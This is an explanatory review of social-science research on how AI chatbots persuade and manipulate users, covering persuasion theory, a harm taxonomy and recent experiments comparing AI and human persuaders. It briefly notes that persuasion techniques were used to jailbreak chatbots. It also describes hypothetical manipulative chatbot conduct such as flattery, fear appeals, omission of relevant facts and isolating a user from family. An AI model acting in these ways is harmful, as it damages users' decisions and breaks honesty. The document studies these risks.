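# How AI chatbots persuade and manipulate their users: what social science shows and what evidence is missing

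## Persuading the model and persuading the user

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how passages continue. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use chatbots for explanations, computer code, company, and advice about health, money and politics. The answers can change what people believe and do, as can the words of a doctor, salesperson or friend. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Researchers on AI persuasion study how strong the influence is, when it harms people, and how anyone could tell.

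### What chatbots refuse, and how people get round it

Developers train chatbots to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT ranks its rules. A few are hard limits that users can't override, such as the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. Most are defaults that users can change. For example, a user can generally override the policy against abusive language by asking the chatbot to mock them for fun.

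Jailbreaking means getting an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Security experts at first looked mainly for algorithms that would do this. In 2024, AI safety researchers instead drew 40 persuasion techniques from social science and found that these techniques also worked on the chatbots of the time. Social scientists had collected the techniques by studying how people influence one another, which raises the question of how they affect a person when a chatbot uses them.

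### What changes when the target is a person

In a jailbreak, the user gets what they wanted, and the harm usually falls on somebody else, such as the victims of a bomb. When a chatbot persuades its user, the person most at risk is the user, who may have come for help with something ordinary. Third parties can still be harmed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that manipulates someone into attacking another person.

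A reader can also judge whether a jailbreak worked by checking the reply for the forbidden material, but the text of a conversation does not show whether the user's beliefs changed. A user may type "good point" without changing her mind, or argue to the end and change it the next day. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mainly objects to tests that look only at a model's output because manipulative wording in a reply does not show that the wording affected anyone's decision.

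Developers have rules about influence. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. But a safety filter that checks one message at a time can't easily enforce such a rule. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. Replies that are harmless alone may do harm through repetition, as when a companion chatbot tells a user every evening that it listens much better than their friends. Or the behaviour may appear only after several exchanges. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long conversations also let a chatbot adjust its approach to each of the user's answers and proceed in steps too small to notice. Humans do not review most of these conversations.

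Safety testing has had the same gap. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most tests examine single exchanges, and that those that run longer mostly assume a user with bad intentions. That assumption suits tests of jailbreaking but doesn't fit a person who asks for advice in good faith.

Researchers use a second AI model to play the user, which is cheap, but the results are only as good as the imitation. Manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, so researchers have to measure its effects on people. Records of real conversations are more authentic than laboratory studies, but companies seldom share them, and they are weak evidence about cause and effect. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a division of labour in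 which experiments with people establish which patterns of wording have which effects, and developers can then test new models for the wording alone.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by deception, by pressure, or by exploiting a bias (a predictable error of judgement, such as fearing a loss more than one values an equal gain). Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Other manipulation, such as playing on someone's guilt, may involve no falsehood.

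Coercion and nudging are related ways of influencing people's choices. A coercer narrows a person's options until only one makes sense, as a robber does with a gun. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose and leaves every option available. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it influences shoppers openly and helps them think. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the placement works outside their awareness and relies on a bias, though the benefit to their health may justify it.

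Researchers disagree on whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. Susser and colleagues use the word only for influence by reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues also use it for manipulation, as do Jones and Bergen (2024) in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. Their reason is that a person or model instructed to change somebody's mind will probably mix sound arguments with tricks, and researchers need a word for the mixture. A fitness coach, for example, might cite the health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The broad sense has become common in AI research, but usage still varies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent.

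"Manipulation" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, trickery, or pressure, and adds that some philosophers think no definition can cover every case. Susser and colleagues, for example, define manipulation as hidden influence. This fits subtle framing but not nagging or guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they are obvious.

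Many definitions also require an intention to manipulate, but as Jones and Bergen note, people disagree about whether a language model can have intentions or beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs as text likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. A researcher can apply that definition to a transcript without first deciding whether the model has intentions or beliefs.

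### Harm in the method and harm in the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative method, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage to the person or others when influence succeeds. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot may use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person may go on to develop an eating disorder. A chatbot may also try to frighten a user into a bad investment and fail, which is still process harm.

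Outcome harm depends heavily on the user. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. This is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, which developers can look for without knowing anything about the user. They also list eight types of harm that AI persuasion may cause. Most of their examples are scenarios that illustrate these types and do not show how often the harms occur.

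| Type of harm | What it damages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money, work, access to resources | A mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to avoid public places, and the user eventually quits their job |
| Physical | Health or life | A user follows a chatbot's incorrect treatment plan and misses effective care |
| Environmental | Living things, soil, water, climate | An AI system talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide |
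| Psychological | Mental and emotional well-being | A chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then does not seek professional help |
| Sociocultural | Relations between people and groups | A romantic companion chatbot persuades a user that no one else cares for them as much |
| Political | Political choice, debate and institutions | A voting-advice chatbot persuades a user to back a candidate who opposes one of the user's core values |
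| Privacy | The right to keep information private | A chatbot persuades a user to hand over passwords or other people's details |
| Autonomy | The ability to make informed choices of one's own | A user comes to rely on AI for decisions about jobs and partners and loses the habit of thinking them through |

Not everyone accepts that a manipulative method is harmful in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plausible that manipulation can wrong a person even while benefiting them, but it also reports the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it merely eases social life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes Susser and colleagues' claim about autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. It argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show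 it by testing. A transcript full of manipulative tactics is evidence of an attempt to manipulate, but it is evidence of harm only for someone who accepts process harm.

### One medical choice, three kinds of advice

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind announcement (King, 2026), contrasts an AI model that gives a person facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. A patient might, for example, ask a chatbot whether to have an operation or stay on medication.

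The chatbot uses rational persuasion if it gives the patient the facts about survival rates, recovery times and side effects for both treatments, and perhaps recommends the operation. If she chooses surgery and suffers a rare complication, the outcome is bad, but the chatbot has not manipulated her.

A chatbot can use fear to push a user into having an operation by exaggerating the danger of waiting, dwelling on how people like her die, and urging her to book today. The exaggeration and pressure make this manipulation, even if the operation turns out to be the right choice. Fear alone would not, since an accurate warning can also be frightening.

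Now suppose every sentence is true and favours the operation. The chatbot mentions the 90% survival rate and the quick relief from pain, but leaves out that many patients need a second operation.

King's two short definitions do not settle whether this advice is rational persuasion or harmful manipulation. She describes rational persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. The one-sided chatbot uses facts, but it is not clearly helping, and whether the choice is harmful depends on the patient's health. If manipulation is a form of pressure, the advice is not manipulative, because it applies no pressure. If manipulation is a form of trickery, the advice can count, since on one version of that account a manipulator draws too much of the target's attention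 to what matters less. On Susser and colleagues' definition, whether the advice is manipulative probably depends on whether the patient could easily find out that she was hearing one side.

El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. They consider the arrangement of information manipulative when it exploits biases to hide or distract from the most relevant facts. A second operation would surely count as relevant, but a minor side effect might not. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line.

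*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives the most exact account of this behaviour, which it calls "rational manipulation" and defines by five conditions. The speaker (1) wants to persuade the listener of a claim, (2) sincerely believes the claim and thinks it justified, (3) knows of a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it, and (4) deliberately omits that fact for fear that it would mislead the listener. The fifth condition is that the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

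A patient who takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser meets the last condition, but one talking to a clinic's clearly labelled sales chatbot does not, because people expect a salesperson to argue one side. Breakey also excuses a speaker who has time only for the strongest points, though this excuse weakens as the conversation gets longer, and chatbots rarely run out of time. The harder problem is that his conditions require a speaker with beliefs and deliberate choices. The deliberate choice is easy to find when a company instructs its chatbot to keep quiet about second operations, but not when the model has picked up the habit in training.

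### How to read an experiment

A typical persuasion experiment asks people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, has them talk to a chatbot, and asks again. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, just from thinking about the question. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants either to the persuasive chatbot or to a control group, which has a different conversation or none. Random assignment tends to spread age, politics and stubbornness evenly across the groups, and more evenly when the groups are larger. If the groups' answers clearly differ at the end, the persuasive conversation very likely caused the difference.

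Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 in the chatbot group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect is 10 percentage points, the difference between the two rises. Its meaning depends on what the control group did. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a trivia experiment in which people's beliefs shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to AI systems and by 9 after they talked to other people, so the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 8 points.

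A percentage point can also stand for one person in a hundred. If 30% of the control group and 35% of the chatbot group sign a petition, the effect is 5 percentage points. An average shift on a belief scale is harder to interpret. A shift of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the others didn't move, and these two results are very different for anyone worried about harm.

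Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

effect in SD = (average in chatbot group − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, a 10-point effect is 0.4 SD. When the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group then scores higher than about 66% of the control group. A study of loneliness on a four-point scale can also report its effect in SDs, so readers can compare the sizes of the two effects. Effects of the same size can still differ in importance. A 0.4 SD shift in patients' willingness to stop taking a medicine could put some of them in hospital, while the same shift in beliefs about a trivia question would harm nobody.

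## What persuasion research predicts about chatbots

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without showing why. To explain the change, researchers use theories that psychologists and marketing scholars have built since the 1940s, mostly by studying articles, speeches, advertisements and salespeople. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes this literature as fragmented, with few findings that hold generally. The theories are therefore more useful for deciding what to look for in a chat than for predicting how large an effect will be.

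### Trust in the source

A source is credible if people think it knows the truth and will tell it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of credibility by giving Yale students articles on four topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They kept the text the same and changed the source named at the end. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% trusted.

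In a study by Hovland and Weiss, students moved towards an article's position in 23.0% of cases when they trusted the source and 6.6% when they didn't, after subtracting those who moved away from it. Both groups did equally well on a quiz about the contents, so distrust had not stopped students from learning the arguments. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people still remember a claim after they stop connecting it with the source that made them doubt it. Psychologists call this delayed gain in persuasion from a distrusted source a sleeper effect. The main analysis used only 61 students, and later researchers found the effect only under certain conditions.

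If the sleeper effect occurs with chatbots, a user may at first dismiss a claim because "it's only a chatbot" but believe it a month later. A study that measures beliefs only at the end of the conversation would miss this.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), Chanthika Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of experiments, finds that more credible sources are usually more persuasive but sometimes less so. For example, people who already favour a proposal may think up more of their own reasons to support it when its advocate seems less credible.

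### Careful thought and shortcuts

By the 1980s, researchers had found that an expert source sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain why. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. It depends on whether people want to do it (perhaps because the topic affects them) and are able to (because they know enough and nothing is distracting them).

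If both conditions hold, the person takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. She compares the arguments with what she knows and forms her opinion from the thoughts this prompts. Weak arguments can even move her away from the position they support. If either condition fails, she takes the peripheral route and looks for a simple cue, such as an expert's name. If she finds no cue, she keeps her old opinion. Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions formed by the central route to last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later counterarguments better. Most cases fall between the two extremes.

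Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students a recorded proposal that all final-year students should have to pass an extra exam. The experimenters varied whether the exam would start next year or in ten years, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the proposal came from a national commission or a high school class. Argument strength mattered more to students who might have to sit the exam, while the source's expertise made a clear difference only to those who wouldn't.

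Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which is careful thought about the message, from heuristic processing, which applies rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right" or "people generally agree with people they like". Heuristics take less effort but are less reliable, so people can be expected to use them when a mistake would matter little. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that heuristic processing is relatively automatic and can happen even when people are not trying to think about the topic.

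Early evidence weakly suggests that opinions last longer when people have thought about them. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview with a likable or unlikable administrator who gave two or six arguments. Some expected to discuss the topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students and asked for their opinions again. Among students who expected no discussion, the likable administrator's effect dropped from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who expected one, it held steady, at 2.48 and then 2.78. But in the first round of answers, the difference between the two groups in what persuaded them was small enough to be due to chance.

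Petty and colleagues also objected that the number of arguments can be a cue. A reader might think "six reasons, it must be true" without considering any of them. This matters for chatbots because they can produce twenty reasons in seconds. If an experiment finds that replies with more facts persuade more, users may have weighed the facts or may just have been impressed by the number of them.

Both models predict that a patient who asks a chatbot about her own operation will respond mainly to the reasons it gives, and that her new opinion will last. Someone idly asking about an election in another country should respond more to the chatbot's confident tone and lose their new opinion sooner.

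The two routes do not match the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Deferring to a competent doctor is a shortcut, but usually a sensible one. A patient who hears only the facts that favour surgery can consider each one carefully and still be misled. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, her mistake will be harder to correct than if she had made it carelessly.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute that there are two routes to persuasion. On their view, "an expert recommends it" is a piece of evidence, and people weigh all evidence in the same way. Experiments seemed to reveal two routes because the arguments were longer and harder to understand than the information about the source. A chatbot can make a complicated argument easy to read, so on this view its arguments should persuade even people who make little effort.

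### Resistance

People also learn persuaders' goals and tactics, and Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how they use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. A chatbot's restaurant tip, for example, looks like help until the user learns that the restaurant paid for it, and then the same sentence looks like an advertisement. Friestad and Wright call this kind of shift a "change of meaning". Coping doesn't have to mean rejecting the tip, since the user may still want to know that the restaurant is open on Sundays.

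The best evidence on disclosure comes from advertising. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets with about 279,000 respondents. Telling people that a sponsor had paid for content made them more resistant to it, and lowered its credibility and their opinion of the brand. It had no significant effect on what they intended to do, such as buy the product. The fall in opinion seemed to depend on people understanding that somebody was trying to influence them; simply recognising the content as advertising had no clear effect on it. This suggests that a small "sponsored" label on a chatbot will do little unless users understand what the chatbot is meant to get them to do. But *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that results on persuasion knowledge, meaning people's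 understanding of persuasion attempts, vary considerably.

Reactance is resistance to pressure, whether or not a hidden motive lies behind it. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel that someone is threatening a freedom become motivated to restore it, often by doing what they were told not to do. For *American Graffiti* (1976), Pennebaker and Sanders put up signs in university toilets and found more graffiti under a sign that forbade writing on the walls "under any circumstances" than under one that said "please". A salesperson with an ulterior motive can avoid causing reactance by being charming. The theory therefore suggests that obvious manipulation may be less effective than subtle manipulation. It predicts, for example, that a chatbot that tells a user she must leave her husband will meet more resistance than one that asks her every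 evening whether she is happy.

William McGuire's inoculation theory holds that a weak attack on a belief can prepare people to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a germ it has never met. People rarely hear arguments against brushing their teeth, for example, so they have little practice defending the habit. In *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion* (1961), McGuire and Papageorgis gave students either more arguments for such beliefs or a few arguments against them with rebuttals. The students who had seen attacks rebutted held on to their beliefs much better when they later faced a stronger attack. The weak attack shows people that their belief is vulnerable and gives them practice in counterarguing, or producing objections to a message. Later researchers have used the method to protect people from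 misinformation.

A chatbot could also use inoculation to isolate someone. If it tells a user, "Your sister will say I'm only a program, but she has never listened to you the way I do", it rebuts the sister's objection before she makes it.

### Treating computers as people

All these theories assume a human persuader, or at least a human author. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people bring some of their social habits to computers. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then rate it. People rated it more favorably when they answered on that computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper. Fogg and Nass, in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), found that praise from a computer pleased people even when they knew it was unrelated to how well they had done. El-Sayed and colleagues cite this experiment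 as a reason to expect flattery to build trust in AI systems.

Researchers use the phrase "computers are social actors" for the idea that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the system is artificial (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*). Chatbots use "I", apologise and ask about the user's day, so they should prompt more of this behaviour than earlier desktop computers did.

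The effect may also fade. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect. She suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them. If she is right, experiments on today's chatbots could overstate how much politeness and liking will matter once people have grown up with the technology.

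### Getting people to say yes

Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs change. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized a short list of compliance techniques. The evidence for each is mixed, and many of the original experiments were small.

**Commitment.** In the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request comes before a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian housewives to let a team of men search their cupboards for two hours and list what they found. About 22% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53% of women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. One explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful. However, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) found only a weak average effect, and nearly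 half of the studies showed no effect or the reverse. *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) did find that a chatbot got more feedback from customers by asking for something small first.

**Reciprocity.** People tend to return favours and concessions. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and 17% said yes. When the experimenter first asked for two years of weekly volunteering and, after students refused, asked for the zoo trip instead, 50% said yes. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports that its effect on what people actually do has grown over the years, and that it works better for requests for money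 than for volunteering. People can also reciprocate to computers. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass found that users did more work for a computer that had just helped them than for a different one.

**Authority.** In the best-known experiment in this field, Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 continued to 450 volts. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons and found that 70% were ready to go on, slightly fewer than in Milgram's time. A chatbot is not physically present as Milgram's experimenter was, so Hovland and Weiss's study of trusted names is probably a better guide to its authority.

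People look to others to decide what is normal or correct, a tendency called social proof. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) found that 44% of hotel guests reused their towels when a card said that most guests did, compared with 35% when it only mentioned the environment. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) found no such advantage in German hotels, though a later analysis that pooled the hotel studies supported the effect.

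Scarcity raises people's intention to buy on average, according to *Scarcity Tactics in Marketing*, a meta-analysis by Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022). In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975), Worchel, Lee and Adewole gave students a biscuit from a jar that held either ten or two, and students found the biscuit more desirable when it came from the jar of two.

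**Emotional appeal.** Most research on emotional appeals is about fear. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Leventhal, Singer and Jones gave students booklets about tetanus. The frightening version changed attitudes more, but only 3% of students got vaccinated if the booklet didn't tell them where and when to go, compared with about 28% if it did. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of some 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. El-Sayed and colleagues note that guilt makes people more likely to agree, while anger sometimes makes them argue back.

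| Technique | Evidence on people | Form in a chat | When it is manipulative | Tested with a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Weak on average, with many null results | "Just tell me your first name", then requests for more and more private details | The chatbot hides the request it is leading up to | Yes, in customer service |
| Reciprocity | Fairly consistent for concessions | "I've spent all evening helping you. Could you do one thing for me?" | The favour or concession is a pretence | Early tests used desktop computers |
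| Authority | Strong, but varies with the setting | "As a medical expert, I recommend..." | The expertise is false or irrelevant | In part: studies have compared chatbots that people took for AI or for a human |
| Social proof | Mixed, with one prominent failed replication | "Most people in your position choose surgery" | The crowd is invented, or its choice is no guide to the user's | Mostly mixed with other tactics |
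| Scarcity | Positive on average for shopping | "This offer ends when you close the chat" | The limit is invented | Mostly mixed with other tactics |
| Emotional appeal | Small to moderate for fear | "Think of your children if you wait" | It exaggerates the danger or plays on a known anxiety | Yes for empathy; fear mostly mixed with other tactics |

Almost all of these techniques can be used without manipulating anyone. For example, it is reasonable to tell someone about a real deadline, or that most surgeons prefer one operation to another. Researchers who count these techniques in transcripts therefore have to check whether the claims were true and relevant, or they will count honest advice as manipulation.

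### A neutral expert or a company's product

Credibility research and the persuasion knowledge model can give opposite predictions for the same chatbot. Credibility research predicts that users will trust it, because it answers questions about law, medicine and car repair without hesitation and has no obvious stake in the answer. The persuasion knowledge model predicts suspicion, because a company that wants users' money and attention made the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues point out that one user may take a reply for authoritative expertise while another takes the same reply for scripted corporate messaging. An experiment that reports only the average effect can hide this difference between users.

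How guarded users are probably depends on the topic too. A company's commercial interest is easier to see when its chatbot recommends a phone than when it explains a vaccine. Users may therefore be less wary of health advice than of shopping advice, even though a mistake about health could do them more harm.

The theories also make conflicting predictions about flattery and personalisation. People agree more with those they like, so a chatbot that compliments its user should be more persuasive. But the persuasion knowledge model predicts that the compliment will backfire if the user recognises it as a tactic. Personal details can make a message more relevant, and *How persuasive is personalized advertising* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, found that personalised advertisements generally persuade more than generic ones, though it also describes both positive and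 negative results in the literature. Petty and Cacioppo argue that relevance makes people think harder, which makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. Reactance theory suggests that a user may also push back if she feels that the chatbot knows too much about her.

Such conflicts are hard to settle because the theories are flexible. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature of a message can act as an argument, act as a cue, or change how hard people think. This helps explain inconsistent results afterwards, but it also means the model can fit almost any result. To test it on a chatbot, researchers have to say in advance which of these roles a feature will play, and for whom.

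### What the older theories did not foresee

Hovland and Weiss's students read a fixed text, and nobody answered the objections they thought of. A chatbot user can type an objection and get a reply to it. Inoculation theory treats counterarguing as a defence against persuasion, but a chatbot can also use each stated objection to decide what to address next. As a result, objections that users keep to themselves may protect them better than those they state.

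Tailored replies also make chatbot persuasion harder to study. Each participant has a different conversation, and Wardle and colleagues note that researchers usually write only a short instruction and leave the rest to the model. Researchers can still use random assignment to show that the chatbot changed people's minds, but they can no longer use it to show which sentence did, as they could when everyone read the same article.

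A chatbot can also explain a point for the twentieth time in the same friendly tone. Human persuaders get tired or offended, and their time costs money, so most give up after a few refusals. A chatbot's persistence helps a pupil struggling with fractions as much as it helps a manipulator, but it makes a difference only if the user stays. Closing a window is easier than walking away from a salesperson, though if people treat chatbots as social actors, some will find it rude to leave.

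Finally, one chatbot can talk to millions of people. Newspapers and television also reach millions, but a chatbot's replies are private and vary from user to user, so critics can't see what everyone else is seeing. At this scale, an effect too small to notice in one person can still matter. A shift of one percentage point in how a million users vote is 10,000 votes. Chatbots can also make social proof misleading. Petty and Cacioppo note that people grow more confident in an opinion when others seem to share it. That is reasonable if the others reached it independently. But if a user's friends all asked the same chatbot, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, and she may have no way of knowing.

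## Experiments with a single persuasive conversation

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, participants rate a statement before and after chatting with an AI model whose instructions (its prompt) tell it to change their rating. The control group usually chats with an AI too, but about something unrelated, such as recycling.

Nearly all these conversations are typed, last around ten minutes and concern politics. Participants come from online panels such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In the largest study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

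### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults who talked to 19 AI models about 707 political positions between December 2024 and May 2025. Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading its arguments. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 10.5. This may be because the model could reply to objections, or because a conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message. A smaller experiment, described in Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026), found no advantage for dialogue over a single basic argument.

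Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot, mattered more. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, seven months apart, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a rise from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. So a campaign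 or a fraudster would not need the most advanced models, or have to get past their developers' safeguards. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no clear difference.

The choice of prompt raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques from human campaigning did less well, and two of them did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking about the listener's experiences and sharing stories before arguing.

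Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the best model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Persuading voters

People may be less willing to change their choice of candidate than their view of a policy. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates.

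The American results were modest. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump.

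Another experiment by Lin's team supports that explanation. It tested a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. When a chatbot argued for the measure, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to the science news site PsyPost. But party loyalty also mattered less on this question, so it is unclear whether the shift came from unfamiliar arguments, weaker loyalties or both.

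How impressive these effects are depends on what they are compared with. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both teams' work, calls AI effective but not extraordinarily persuasive. But most political advertising has very little effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

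### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Studies have also compared AI with human persuaders, but early ones often used ordinary panel members, who had little skill and little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much better persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

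The human persuaders in the first experiment were 132 ordinary panel members, the 87 best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
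|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they were one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

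The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to message lengths and delays similar to the debaters'. Normally the AI wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's lead may therefore be specific to typed conversation, since it could not speak 300 words in a second.

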